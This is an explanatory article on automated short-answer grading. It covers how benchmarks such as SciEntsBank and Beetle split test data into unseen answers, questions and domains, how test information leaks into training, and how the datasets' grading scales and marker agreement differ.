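# Automated short-answer grading on new questions and new courses: benchmark splits, grading scales and how well models transfer

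## Short-answer grading and the problem of new questions

Automated short-answer grading uses a computer program to score brief free-text answers for their content. "Scoring" and "grading" mean the same thing in this field. Teachers set short-answer questions because students have to produce the answer, rather than just recognize it as they do in multiple-choice questions, but marking the answers is slow.

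*The Influence of Variance in Learner Answers on Automatic Content Scoring* (Horbach and Zesch, 2019) describes short answers as typically ranging from a single phrase to two or three sentences, longer than a gap-fill response and shorter than an essay. *Survey on Automated Short Answer Grading with Deep Learning* (Haller, Aldea and colleagues, 2022) allows longer answers, of around 50 words and sometimes 100. It also sets two conditions that probably matter more than length. Students must show their own knowledge instead of copying from a supplied text, and the question must be closed enough to limit what counts as right. Asking students what they liked about an article fails the second condition, because how a student argues for an opinion may matter more than the opinion.

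An essay grader usually rates style, grammar and spelling along with content, while a short-answer grader should grade only the content. In one of Horbach and Zesch's examples, a student defining voltage wrote "electrial stat" for "electrical state" and should not lose marks for the misspellings.

### A question, a rubric and four answers

A grader receives the question, the student's answer and a standard for judging it, and returns a score. The standard can be a reference answer (a model answer by the teacher or test author), a rubric (a written description of what an answer must contain to earn each score level), or a set of answers that people have already marked. Funayama, Asazuma and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Cost*, define the task as assigning each answer to question *p* a whole number from 0 to *N*<sub>*p*</sub>. The maximum score depends on the question, so a grader applied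 to a new question may also have to use a new scale.

Here is an invented example from a school science test.

**Question:** A battery and two bulbs form a single loop. One bulb burns out. What happens to the other bulb, and why?

**Reference answer:** The other bulb goes out, because there is a gap in the circuit and no current can flow.

**Rubric:**

- Incorrect (0): the answer states neither that the other bulb goes out nor that the loop is no longer complete.
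- Partially correct (1): the answer states one of these, but not both.
- Correct (2): the answer states both.

| Student | Answer | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | It goes out because there is a gap and no current can flow. | 2 |
| Ben | It goes off as well. They are on one loop, so when one blows the electricity has no way round. | 2 |
| Cleo | It goes out because the battery is flat. | 1 |
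| Dan | It stays on and gets brighter because it gets all the current. | 0 |

Ben is the difficult case. He understands the circuit as well as Ana does, but he mentions no gap and no current.

Real rubrics look much like this one. *ALICE* (Sun, Gombert and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of German school answers in science and mathematics. One question requires two "the more… the more" statements about aligning a solar cell. The rubric gives level 0 for no such statement, level 1 for one about either the angle or the lit area, and level 2 for two that cover both. The sample solution mentions electrical energy and a cell perpendicular to the radiation source. One student instead wrote about voltage and about light shining more directly on the panel.

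A rubric can provide grading information that a reference answer lacks. Sun and colleagues object that comparing an answer with a reference measures only how close it is to the best answer, and gives little signal about wrong or half-right ones. Cleo's answer, for example, falls short of the reference, but the reference does not specify how much credit to give for the right outcome without the right reason. Horbach and Zesch make a related point about complex questions, where a few reference answers cannot cover the range of correct ideas and misconceptions, so test authors tend to supply scoring guidelines instead.

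Rubrics are either exclusive or additive. The bulb rubric is exclusive, so each answer belongs at exactly one level, and that level is the score. An additive rubric lists separate criteria and sums the points for those the answer meets. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues, 2026) uses an additive rubric for two biology questions on why smoking and anaemia make exercise harder. Its ten yes-or-no criteria give a total from 0 to 10. An additive version of the bulb rubric would award one point for the outcome and one for the reason. The four totals would be the same, but the marks would also show whether Cleo missed the outcome or the reason.

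Rubric levels that are exclusive in use often overlap in wording. Without the words "but not both", Ana's answer would satisfy the middle level of the bulb rubric as well as the top one. The ALICE team had a language model compare neighbouring levels in their own rubrics and found that the levels often overlapped in meaning and seldom contradicted each other. *Training data generation for context-dependent rubric-based short answer grading* (2026) describes a procedure meant to prevent this, in which one language model writes descriptions for full, partial and no credit, under an instruction to avoid any overlap, and a second model checks the result. Where overlap remains, a grader has to find the level that fits an answer best, because the answer may satisfy more than one.

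### Three ways to grade

Most automated graders in research learn from marked answers. Older ones count words and short phrases and use statistics to find which of them go with high scores. Newer ones start from a pretrained model, a neural network that has already processed a very large amount of text, typically by predicting missing or following words. Through that training, the network learns to represent phrases with similar meanings, such as "goes out" and "goes off", in similar ways. Fine-tuning then continues the training on marked answers. The model predicts a score, and an algorithm compares it with the human score and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to reduce the error. Funayama and colleagues, for instance, minimise the average of (*s* − *m*(*x*))², where *s* is the human score for answer *x* and *m*(*x*) is the model's. If the model instead picks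 one label from a fixed list, researchers call the set-up sequence classification. Training can require a lot of data. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues used responses from 669 students to train 20 classifiers, one for each of the ten criteria on each of their two questions.

Another approach compares the student's answer with a reference answer or a rubric. The simplest version accepts an answer if its similarity to the reference answer is above some threshold. Counting shared words is a poor measure of similarity. Only three of the 20 words in Ben's correct answer appear in the reference answer ("goes", "the" and "no"), against five of Cleo's eight and four of Dan's twelve, so his answer ranks below a partial one and a wrong one. Pretrained models help because they can compare meanings instead of spellings. Bexte, Horbach and Zesch (2023), in *Similarity-Based Content Scoring*, fine-tune such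 a model on pairs of answers, with a target of 1 if both earned the same score and 0 if they did not. A new answer then takes the score of the most similar marked answer. This method also needs marked answers, but the model learns a relation between two texts from them. With a rubric, the program compares the answer with the description of every level and chooses the best match, a method called rubric retrieval.

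The newest approach is to prompt a large language model, a pretrained model big enough to follow written instructions and reply in text. The prompt is the text given to the model, which here consists of the question, the rubric, the student's answer and a request for a score. In zero-shot prompting, the prompt contains no marked answers and the model has not been trained on the grading task. Few-shot prompting adds a handful of marked examples to the prompt without changing the model's parameters. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), an economics experiment, graded an open question zero-shot in the same format as the bulb example, except that its rubric also included short sample answers for each level. GPT-5-mini received each participant's response, the three-level rubric and a fixed instruction in Spanish to grade with extreme rigour and infer nothing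 that the response did not state. It returned 0, 1 or 2 with a brief explanation. Sun, Gombert and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Spans are Label Representations*, point out two practical drawbacks of prompting: sending student writing to a commercial service raises privacy problems, and models large enough to grade well without training are expensive to run locally.

These approaches overlap. A fine-tuned classifier can take the rubric as part of its input, and rubric retrieval normally involves fine-tuning. For a new question, the important difference is which materials a grader needs before it can score the first answer. A teacher can write a reference answer and a rubric along with the question, but marked answers are available only after students have sat the test and someone has marked it.

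### Why new questions are the practical test

Teachers write new questions every term. Bexte, Horbach and colleagues (2024), in *Scoring with Confidence?*, studied a university statistics exam and noted that high-stakes questions are usually not re-used, which sharply limits how many answers are worth marking by hand to set up automated grading. They therefore allowed their graders only five reference answers per score level, about as many as a teacher might make up. Funayama and colleagues see the same obstacle in schools and online courses, which have few questions and little money, because each question has its own rubric and reference answer and so needs its own marked data. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) calls large sets of task-specific marked answers "often impossible" to collect.

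Funayama and colleagues trained graders on between 10 and 200 marked answers to the target question. A class of 30 cannot supply 200 answers, and a teacher who marked all 30 for training would have none left to grade automatically. In a lecture course of 300, marking 200 answers by hand leaves 100 for the automated grader.

One fair objection is that some courses hardly change. Haller and colleagues describe question pools that grow slowly from year to year, so old questions return and marked answers to them accumulate. For such a course, it makes sense to train a grader on last year's scripts and measure its performance on new answers to old questions. The case is weaker for a class test that a teacher has just written.

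A program can grade a familiar question rather well without any information about the subject. Suppose several hundred students have answered the bulb question, and a simple program has worked out from their marked answers which phrases earned marks. It adds 1 for "goes out" or "goes off", adds 1 for "gap" and subtracts 1 for "stays on". A total of 2 means correct, 1 means partially correct, and anything lower means incorrect. (The weights are invented, but real systems of this type work on the same principle, with thousands of phrases.) Ana gets 2, Cleo 1 and Dan 0, all matching the teacher's scores. Ben gets 1, a point too few, because "no way round" was too rare in the training answers to earn a weight. A few dozen more marked answers with that phrase would correct his score.

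Next term the teacher changes the wiring. The two bulbs now sit on separate branches, each with its own path to the battery, so when one burns out, the other stays lit because its branch still makes a complete loop. One student writes "It stays on because its branch still makes a full loop", which is correct, and the program gives it 0. Another writes "It goes out because there is a gap in the circuit", which earned full marks last term but is now wrong on both counts, and the program gives it 2. The vocabulary has barely changed, but the program's weights now favor the wrong answer.

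Horbach and Zesch describe the same reversal with real material. For a question on what voltage is, a program can learn that "electrical states" signals a correct answer and "battery" an incorrect one. If the next question asks for the power source in an experiment, "battery" may well be correct. Fine-tuning a pretrained model does not solve this problem. The model would probably recognise Ben's "no way round" as a gap in the circuit, but if all its training answers came from the first bulb question, it has still learned that a gap earns marks. A fixed list of labels is another obstacle, because a classifier built for three levels cannot output a fourth.

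Because of such errors, a student who understands the circuit may lose marks in an exam, or may start to abandon a correct idea after a practice program marks it wrong. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues worry most about students with partly correct answers, because their knowledge is still forming and they stand to gain most from accurate feedback.

Some of what a grader learns should apply to new questions. Funayama and colleagues call this the scoring principle: an answer earns a high score if it contains the information that the rubric asks for. The principle holds for both bulb questions, but a grader can apply it only if it receives the new rubric, or key phrases from it, along with the answer. For the same reason, Horbach and Zesch expected graders that compare two texts to transfer more easily than graders that learn which words to reward. But when Bexte, Horbach and Zesch tested this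 in 2023, with models that had also seen some marked answers to the new question, the graders that compare texts showed no general advantage. Since a grader's design alone can't establish how well it transfers, benchmarks measure transfer directly, with separate test sets for unseen answers, unseen questions and unseen domains.

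## How the test splits are built: unseen answers, unseen questions, unseen domains

The three test sets became standard through SemEval-2013 Task 7, part of a recurring series of shared tests for language software. In this competition, nine teams built programs to label students' answers as correct, incomplete, contradictory and so on. Dzikovska, Nielsen and colleagues (2013) wanted to encourage tutoring programs that could move between subjects with little or no change, using only a question and a reference answer. To test how close the entrants came, they had to keep some questions, and some whole subjects, out of the training data.

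The answers come from two collections, SciEntsBank and Beetle. SciEntsBank contains answers to standardised science tests by North American schoolchildren in grades 3 to 6. The tests come in modules on separate subjects, such as magnetism and electricity. Beetle contains answers that undergraduates typed into Beetle II, a tutoring program for basic electricity and electronics.

### The construction, step by step

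The design came from an earlier experiment on the same school tests. In 2008 Nielsen, Ward and Martin, in *Classification Errors in a Domain-Independent Assessment System*, set aside three of 16 modules, then 22 of the 233 questions in the other 13 modules, and then about 6% of the remaining answers. Dzikovska, Nielsen and Brew (2012), in *Towards Effective Tutorial Feedback for Explanation Questions*, who prepared the data for the competition, took over an existing split of this kind for SciEntsBank. In outline, the construction went like this:

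1. The researchers removed questions that suited the task badly. Some made no sense without a chart or graph, some had several unrelated right answers, and some called for more than two sentences. They also dropped any question for which more than 80% of the answers had the same label or fewer than three were correct. This left 197 questions in 15 modules.
2. They set aside every question and answer from three of the 15 modules as the unseen-domains set (UD).
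3. From the other twelve modules they picked questions at random and set aside all the answers to them as the unseen-questions set (UQ).
4. For each question still left, they picked some of the answers at random as the unseen-answers set (UA). Everything else became training data.

Beetle has no unseen-domains split because it covers only one subject, as Heilman and Madnani (2013) note in *ETS*, which describes their competition entry. The 2012 plan was to hold out 9 of Beetle's 56 questions and about 15% of the answers to the other 47, but in the competition data the unseen-answers (UA) share is closer to 10%.

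| Set | SciEntsBank answers | SciEntsBank questions | Beetle answers | Beetle questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 4,969 | 135 | 3,941 | 47 |
| UA | 540 | the same 135 | 439 | the same 47 |
| UQ | 733 | 62, shared between UQ and UD | 819 | 9 |
| UD | 4,562 | (see UQ) | none | none |

The answer counts and the totals of 197 and 56 questions come from the task paper, which doesn't give the number of questions in each test set. Heilman and Madnani report 135 and 47 training questions, which leaves 62 and 9 for testing. Neither paper makes clear how the 62 are divided between UQ and UD.

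Three of the 15 modules supply 42% of all SciEntsBank answers and 78% of its test answers, so a score pooled across its three test sets mostly measures performance on UD. The organisers avoided this by scoring each set separately and taking a simple mean over the five sets. The SciEntsBank UA set averages just four answers per question.

Published sizes for Beetle can also mislead. Haller and colleagues list 17,198 training pairs, more than four times the number of answers in the task paper. Beetle has up to 14 reference answers per question, so the larger figure probably counts each student answer once for every reference answer. If so, randomly splitting the pairs would put copies of the same student answer in both the training and test data.

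### What a score on each set can show

A UA score estimates how well a grader will do when new students answer an old question. That is enough for a course that reuses its questions, but it does not show whether the grader will fail when a question changes, as the phrase-counting program did with the bulb question.

On a UQ set the question and the reference answer are new, but the subject, the students' age and the labels are the same as in the training data. Dzikovska and colleagues mention that Beetle has a number of similar questions whose model answers follow one template, roughly "terminal X is connected to the positive (or negative) battery terminal". If one such question is in the training data and another is in the UQ set, the grader has already been trained on the form of a good answer. This could help the grader, but it could also mislead it, because an answer naming the positive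 terminal may be right for one question and wrong for the other.

UD also tests graders on subjects that are absent from the training data. In their 2012 paper, Dzikovska and colleagues describe UQ as a test of near transfer and UD as a test of far transfer, but they add that the held-out subjects are all still science. The answers also come from the same test series and the same grade levels. A good UD score is therefore decent evidence that a grader could handle a new unit of primary-school science, but weak evidence that it could handle a university law exam.

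The sets measure such different things that a score is close to useless without the name of its test set. Galhardi, de Mattos Senefonte and colleagues left two earlier papers out of their comparison in *Exploring Distinct Features for Automatic Short Answer Grading* for this reason. Their own system uses question-specific words and character sequences on the UA sets but drops them on UQ and UD, where they would be meaningless. This is a sensible way to build a grader, but it means the UA and UQ scores come from two different models, so the difference between them doesn't measure how far either model's score falls on unseen questions.

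### Other ways to divide the data

The simplest split shuffles all the answers and sets some aside for testing. This tests only unseen answers, even if nobody intended that. If a question has 30 answers and the test set is 20% of the data, the chance that all 30 land in the test set, leaving none for training, is about 1 in 10<sup>21</sup>. *Finetuning Transformer Models to Build ASAG System* (2021) properly accounts for this. It uses a random split of the Mohler dataset, a collection of computer-science answers, and compares those results only with results on SciEntsBank's unseen-answers (UA) set, leaving out the unseen-questions and unseen-domains sets.

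Many benchmarks have only a UA test set. This is true of three of the six public ones that Sun and colleagues assembled for their paper on rubric spans. Two others have UA and UQ, and only SciEntsBank has all three splits.

Leave-one-question-out testing gives a UQ result for a dataset without a UQ set. A researcher trains a model on all the questions but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for every question. The method suits a dataset like ASAP-SAS, which has thousands of answers but only ten questions. The result on a fixed UQ set of two questions would depend heavily on which two were chosen, whereas ten rounds give ten scores and show how much they vary. However, this takes ten training runs instead of one, and the scores are not independent, because any two of the models share most of their training data. Nielsen and colleagues did the same with whole modules, training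 on 12 and testing on the thirteenth, to test performance on unseen domains.

A researcher can also hold out an entire dataset. Sun and colleagues train one model on several English benchmarks and test it on three others, one each in English, Portuguese and German. This setup is the closest to that of a school installing a ready-made grader. Its results are also the hardest to interpret, because the course, the students, the grading scale and often the language all change at once, and any of these could cause a low score.

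| Division | What is new in the test | What a good score may still depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Random rows, or UA | The answer | Phrases that earned marks on the same question |
| UQ, or one question left out in turn | The question and its standard | Familiar subject matter, similar questions, the same scale |
| UD, or one module left out in turn | The subject as well | The same test series, age group and labels |
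| Whole dataset held out | Usually the course, students and scale, sometimes the language | Chance similarities between the datasets |

### How information leaks from test to training

A leak occurs when a grader gets information in training that it would not have in real use, so its test score overstates how well it will do.

Beetle II's students noticed the tutor's template and copied it, so different students typed exactly the same sentence. Dzikovska and colleagues removed these duplicates because the same text would probably have appeared in both training and test data and inflated the results. They kept answers that differed only by a spelling mistake because a working system would have to handle them. Both decisions are defensible. Students do repeat each other when answers are one or two words long, and a grader should recognise a repeated answer. But a UA set full of near-copies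 mostly measures whether the grader can recognise repeated answers.

Shared reading passages can undermine a UQ set. Some ASAP-SAS questions are about a text of one or two pages, according to Haller and colleagues, and the Japanese dataset RIKEN-SAS also has reading passages. If one question about a passage is in the training set and another is in the test set, the grader has already trained on hundreds of graded answers that mention the same characters and events. To avoid this, the researcher has to hold out the passage with all its questions.

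The same students may also appear in both the training and test sets. A strong student tends to write well on every question, and a model may learn to reward that student's phrasing instead of the content. In their baseline experiments, Dzikovska and colleagues did not separate students, and judged that this should have little effect. That is easier to accept for a large collection of school tests than for Beetle. They describe its source as 73 undergraduates who each spent three to five hours on the same lesson, so even when questions are held out, almost every student in the test set must have answered training questions too. A strict test would hold out both students and questions, but it would discard a lot of data, because it could not use the training students' answers to the test questions or the test students' answers to the training questions.

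Tuning is less visible because it happens outside the training data. If researchers try twenty settings and publish the one with the best UQ score, they have used the test questions to choose it. A separate development set avoids this, but it has to match the test set. For benchmarks without one, Sun and colleagues set aside a random 10% of the training answers to decide which version of the model to keep. This leaks nothing from the test set, but it selects the version that is best on unseen answers, which may not be the best on unseen questions.

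Nielsen and colleagues used held-out modules both to tune their classifier and to test it. The classifier judged separate pieces of each reference answer, and they suspected that it had overfitted to clusters of near-identical student answers. Training on fewer examples might therefore help it on new subjects. They chose the number of examples by leaving out one training module at a time, before testing on the three test modules. Accuracy on those modules rose from 61.4% to 68.8%.

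Calibration can leak in the same way. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) uses SciEntsBank's UD set to study whether a grader's stated confidence matches how often it is right. It uses 10% of the answers to adjust the confidence estimates and tests on the other 90%. The split is by answer, and the UD set has at most 62 questions, so the roughly 450 calibration answers almost certainly share many questions with the test answers. This is a fair simulation of a teacher who first marks a few answers to each new question, but it doesn't show how the confidence estimates would behave on a subject with no marked answers.

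*SciEntsBank*, a public copy of the data that the user nkazi uploaded to Hugging Face, includes the labels for all three test sets. The web text used to pretrain a large language model may include some of these answers and their labels, in which case the answers are not strictly unseen for that model.

### Why the number of questions matters more than the number of answers

The UQ set of ALICE, the German benchmark, has 3,096 answers to only 22 questions, which Sun and colleagues drew at random from 112. If a grader misinterprets one rubric, it may mark a hundred answers wrong in the same way, and we learn little more from those hundred errors than from the first few.

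Survey statisticians have a standard correction for data that come in clusters like this:

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of answers and *m* is the average number per question. The correlation *r* measures how closely the grader's results on two answers to the same question are related. It is 0 if grading one answer correctly makes the grader no more or less likely to grade another correctly, and 1 if the grader always gets either all or none of a question's answers right. *n*<sub>eff</sub> is the number of unrelated answers that would give an equally precise estimate.

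For ALICE, *m* is 3,096 / 22, or about 141. If *r* is 0.05, the divisor is 1 + 140 × 0.05 = 8, so the test set is equivalent to roughly 3,096 / 8 = 387 independent answers. For a grader with an accuracy of 80%, the 95% margin of error grows from about ±1.4 percentage points to about ±4.

The value of 0.05 is an assumption for this example, and the result depends heavily on it. The effective number would be about 815 if *r* were 0.02, and about 206 if *r* were 0.10. A researcher can estimate the real value from a grader's results on each question, and it will differ between graders.

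More answers to the same questions barely help. Collecting another 3,096 answers to ALICE's 22 questions would raise the effective number of answers only from about 390 to 410, and no quantity of further answers could raise it above 440 (22 divided by 0.05). Collecting the extra answers from 22 new questions instead would double it to about 775.

Under the same assumption, Beetle's 819 UQ answers in the SemEval data are equivalent to about 150 independent ones, because they come from only nine questions. SciEntsBank's 540 UA answers are spread over 135 questions and are equivalent to about 470, so the set with fewer answers has the larger effective sample. UD answers are also clustered by module, since each question belongs to one. Thousands of answers make the UD score precise for those three modules, but they provide a sample of only three for estimating performance on new subjects in general.

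The formula is only a guide, because it assumes that every question has the same number of answers and applies only to plain averages such as accuracy. ALICE's held-out questions are uneven, with 470 answers to two physics questions and 497 to five mathematics questions. Uneven clusters usually lower the effective number further, and any statement about transfer in physics rests on those two questions. For other measures of agreement, a researcher can repeatedly resample whole questions with replacement, recompute the score each time and see how widely it varies.

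### Poor transfer or harder questions?

A grader may score lower on UQ than on UA for reasons other than poor transfer. The two sets contain different questions, and the new ones may be harder or have a different mix of subjects and scores. Random selection evens out these differences only when there are many questions. In ALICE, mathematics rises from under 6% of the answers in UA to 16% in UQ, while physics falls from 29% to 15%. A grader that was weak in mathematics would score lower on UQ even if it transferred perfectly.

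One check is to grade both sets with a method that isn't trained on marked answers. Nielsen and colleagues had such a method, a rule that counts a piece of the reference answer as understood if both of its key words occur in the student's answer.

| Accuracy in the 2008 experiment | UA | UQ |
|---|---|---|
| Key-word rule | 56.1% | 63.4% |
| Trained classifier | 75.5% | 61.7% |

The classifier scored 13.8 points lower on the unseen questions, while the word-matching rule scored 7.3 points higher. The rule has no training, so poor transfer can't affect it, and its gain suggests that the unseen questions were easier. If they were also 7.3 points easier for the classifier, then having no marked answers to them lowered its score by about 21 points, about one and a half times the raw drop. This estimate is rough because questions that are easy for a word-matching rule may not be easy for a trained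 model.

In Beetle the bias probably goes the other way. Dzikovska and colleagues ran a simple baseline that measures how many words an answer shares with the question and the reference answer. When it labeled answers correct or incorrect, its macro-F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that gives both labels equal weight) fell from 0.788 on UA to 0.725 on UQ. The baseline uses only the amount of overlap, not which words are shared, so it has little question-specific knowledge to lose, and the drop suggests that the nine held-out questions were harder. But it did learn from the training questions how much overlap correct answers usually have, so some of the drop may be poor transfer. On SciEntsBank the same baseline improved slightly, from 0.617 on UA to 0.630 on UQ and 0.650 on UD. A prompted language model with no training on the task can serve as a similar check on difficulty.

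A cleaner method keeps the test answers fixed and changes only the training data. The researcher splits the answers to the held-out questions into two halves and trains two graders. One is trained only on answers to other questions, while the other has some of those answers replaced by an equal number from the first half. Both then grade the second half. Because the test answers are the same, question difficulty cancels out, and the difference between the two scores shows how much training on marked answers to the held-out questions affects performance.

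## The datasets and their grading scales

Most published results on short-answer grading come from a few datasets. In 2022 Haller and colleagues named four as the most widely used: SciEntsBank, Beetle, ASAP-SAS and a set of computer-science answers from the University of North Texas, known as either Mohler, after its first author, or Texas. The newer datasets in the table add engineering courses and other languages. Most entries in the agreement column are kappa values, which are 1 if two markers always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance.

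| Dataset | Language, students, subject | Answers / questions | Markers and agreement | Scale | Standard supplied | Test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciEntsBank | English; grades 3–6, North America; science | 10,804 / 197 | Researchers; kappa 0.73 on pieces of answers | Five labels, merged into three or two | Reference answer | UA, UQ, UD |
| Beetle | English; US undergraduates; electricity | 5,199 / 56 | Trained annotators; kappa 0.69 | As SciEntsBank | Reference answers | UA, UQ |
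| Mohler (2011) | English; US undergraduates; data structures | 2,273 / 80 | Two graduate students; same grade for 57.7% of answers | 0–5, mean of two grades | Reference answer | No fixed sets |
| ASAP-SAS | English; science and reading | 22,267 / 10 | – | 0–2 or 0–3, depending on the question | Rubric | UA |
| SAF | English and German; English part on computer networks | about 4,500 / 30 | – | – | Reference answer | – |
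| EngSAF | English; engineering students at one institute | 5,814 / 119 | Course staff; kappa 0.65 in a check of 300 answers | Three levels | Reference answer | UA, UQ |
| PT-ASAG | Portuguese | 3,656 or about 13,000 / 8 | – | Four levels | Reference answer | UA |
| RIKEN-SAS | Japanese; reading passages | about 31,000 / 34 | – | Points for separate criteria | Rubric with key phrases | – |
| ISTUDIO | English | 6,532 / 6 | – | Three levels | Reference answer for each level | UA |
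| ALICE | German; school science and mathematics | 16,572 / 112 | Subject experts; weighted kappa 0.65–0.86 on concept and skill labels | Three levels | Rubric and reference answer | UA, UQ |

The rows for ASAP-SAS, SAF, PT-ASAG, RIKEN-SAS and ISTUDIO mostly follow two overviews by Sun and colleagues. A dash marks a detail that those overviews leave out, such as the students' ages or how well the markers agreed.

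### Why published sizes differ

"The Mohler dataset" may refer to versions with as few as 630 answers or as many as 2,442. Mohler and Mihalcea (2009) collected the first version for *Text-to-text Semantic Similarity for Automatic Short Answer Grading*. It has 630 answers from three assignments in a data structures course, each with seven questions answered by 30 students. The dataset catalogue in IPN's *Software & Data* lists this version.

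*Learning to Grade Short Answer Questions using Semantic Similarity Measures* (Mohler, Bunescu and Mihalcea, 2011) extended the set to 80 questions from ten assignments and two examinations. The paper reports 2,273 answers, fewer than the 2,480 there would be if all 31 students had answered everything, because some skipped assignments. Its breakdown of the markers' agreement adds up to only 2,241. The difference is almost certainly the 32 answers that the researchers used to train one component of their grader and then removed from the data.

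Haller and colleagues list 2,442 answers to 85 questions. The copy described in Hugging Face's *Mohler ASAG* has 87 questions, six of which only ask students to select or order items. At about 28 answers each, those six would add 168 answers, almost exactly the difference between 2,273 and 2,442. The larger total therefore probably includes them, although the question counts don't match exactly. The smaller figure, 2,273, is better for free-text grading.

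Dzikovska and colleagues report roughly 3,000 answers for Beetle in their task paper, but the label counts in that paper add up to 5,199. ALICE's overview repeats the lower figure, which may be left over from the 2012 version, with its 2,729 training answers. For ASAP-SAS, Haller and colleagues count only the training data, about 17,200 answers.

Papers give two sizes for SAF, the Short Answer Feedback dataset. *I understand why I got this grade* (Aggarwal, Sil and colleagues, 2024) gives about 2,000 answers because it counts only the English part. The other figure, 4,500, includes the German part, which must therefore be slightly larger. The PT-ASAG figures are harder to reconcile. ALICE's overview gives 13,000 answers, while the paper on rubric spans, by an overlapping team in the same year, trains and tests on 3,656. The smaller number may be a subset or a different release, so two results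 on PT-ASAG are comparable only if both papers state how many answers they used.

### Five labels that do not form a scale

The SemEval labels, which SciEntsBank and Beetle share, are meant to help a tutoring program choose its next response. Dzikovska and colleagues based them on the kinds of error that human tutors handle differently:

- **Correct:** the answer is a complete paraphrase of the reference answer.
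- **Partially correct, incomplete:** the answer has some of the right content and contradicts none of it. A tutor would confirm that part and ask for the rest.
- **Contradictory:** the answer conflicts with some part of the reference answer. The student has to change it, because adding more will not repair it.
- **Irrelevant:** the answer is about the subject but does not address the question.
- **Non-domain:** the answer has no subject content, as in "I don't know". The student may be confused or frustrated.

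The bulb question from the first section needs three more invented students to cover all five.

| Student | Answer | Rubric score | 5-way label | 3-way label | 2-way label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | It goes out because there is a gap and no current can flow. | 2 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Ben | It goes off as well. They are on one loop, so when one blows the electricity has no way round. | 2 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
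| Eva | It goes out. | 1 | Partially correct, incomplete | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Cleo | It goes out because the battery is flat. | 1 | Contradictory | Contradictory | Incorrect |
| Dan | It stays on and gets brighter because it gets all the current. | 0 | Contradictory | Contradictory | Incorrect |
| Finn | Bulbs turn electricity into light and heat. | 0 | Irrelevant | Incorrect | Incorrect |
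| Gita | I don't know. | 0 | Non-domain | Incorrect | Incorrect |

Cleo's teacher gives her a point for the right outcome, but her reason is wrong. She gets the same SemEval label as Dan because an error takes precedence over anything correct in the answer. Eva earns the same point as Cleo but gets a different label. No conversion from labels to points can reproduce the teacher's scores for all three.

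Researchers still convert these labels to numbers. One merged collection on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, gives a SciEntsBank answer a grade of 2 and rescales it to 0.667, which implies equal steps from 0 to 3. The copy by nkazi stores the labels as codes: 0 for correct, 1 for contradictory, 2 for partially correct, 3 for irrelevant and 4 for non-domain. The order of these codes has no meaning, but a measure that takes distance into account would treat a contradictory answer as closer to correct than a partially correct one.

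The 3-way and 2-way versions were meant to attract researchers in textual entailment, who build programs that decide whether one text implies another. The question and a correct student answer should together imply the reference answer. In a sample that Dzikovska and colleagues checked, answers with any label other than "correct" never implied the reference answer, but some correct answers didn't either, because they left out details that a teacher would assume the student knew. "Correct" in these datasets therefore means that the student seems to understand, a looser standard than logical implication.

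The 3-way task merges labels so that its "incorrect" class includes both Eva's half-right answer and "I don't know", while Cleo's and Dan's errors share a separate class. A program can therefore do well on this task without distinguishing students who know half the answer from those who know nothing. Partially correct answers make up 54% of the "incorrect" class in the SciEntsBank training data and 75% in Beetle's.

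Sun and colleagues' paper on rubric spans uses a different 3-way version, which keeps "partially correct" as the middle level and merges contradictory, irrelevant and non-domain answers into "incorrect". This is closer to a grading scale, although Cleo would now get no credit. SciEntsBank's UA set has 233 correct, 58 contradictory and 249 incorrect answers under the original classes, and 233 correct, 113 partially correct and 194 incorrect under the new ones. Papers call both versions "3-way", but scores on the two aren't comparable.

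The original labels also differ between the two datasets. Beetle's annotators had a category for completely wrong answers, which the organisers converted to "contradictory". In SciEntsBank, an answer that neither contains nor contradicts any part of the reference answer becomes "irrelevant". Contradictory answers make up 27% of Beetle's training data and 10% of SciEntsBank's, while irrelevant ones make up 3% and 22%, so the two labels together cover about 30% and 32%. Undergraduates and young children may well make different kinds of mistakes, but much of the difference probably comes from the coding rules. A classifier trained on one dataset would therefore separate contradictory from irrelevant answers incorrectly on the other.

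### How the marks came about

SciEntsBank's kappa of 0.73 measures how well the original markers agreed when judging separate pieces of each reference answer, not how well they agreed on the labels that researchers use. For the bulb question, the pieces might be that the other bulb goes out, that there is a gap and that no current flows. Dzikovska and colleagues derived the labels from these judgments by rule. An answer is contradictory if it contradicts any piece. Otherwise it is correct if the student understood every piece, partially correct if the student understood some, and irrelevant if the student understood none.

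The rules produced some errors. For the competition, four organisers agreed on a standard by going through about 100 answers together. One of them then checked all the test data, but they lacked the resources to check the training data. Automated graders are therefore trained on noisier labels than they are tested on, and the test labels depend heavily on one person's judgement. Beetle's kappa of 0.69 also predates the final labels, since it measures agreement on the annotators' more detailed categories.

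The Mohler dataset publishes both markers' grades, which makes their disagreement easy to see. One marker was the course's teaching assistant and the other was one of the researchers. They received a scale from 0 to 5 and no further instructions. Their grades were at least two points apart on 19% of answers, and nine answers got a 0 from one marker and a 5 from the other. The teaching assistant was more generous, averaging 4.43 against the researcher's 3.94, and gave the higher grade in 77% of disagreements.

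One question in the 2009 version asked what a function signature includes. The reference answer was the function's name and the types of its parameters. A student wrote "input parameters and return type", and the two markers gave it a 1 and a 5. Mohler and Mihalcea concede that the reference answer may be too narrow, since some material on the web includes the return type. The official grade is the mean, 3, so an automated grader that matched either marker would be two points off.

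Averaging also creates half-point steps that no marker used. In another copy of the data on Hugging Face, individual grades go up to 10 but the averages only go up to 5, so a single marker's grades may need rescaling before training.

EngSAF uses real exam marks awarded by instructors and teaching assistants in 25 undergraduate and graduate engineering courses. Aggarwal and colleagues reduced these marks to three levels: full marks became "correct", zero became "incorrect" and everything in between became "partially correct". This puts 119 questions on a common scale but discards most of the information about how good a partial answer was. On a ten-mark question, for example, answers worth 0.5 and 9.5 get the same label. The reduction also doesn't adjust for different standards across courses, so an answer that a strict instructor gave 9 is "partially correct" even if a lenient one might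 have given it full marks.

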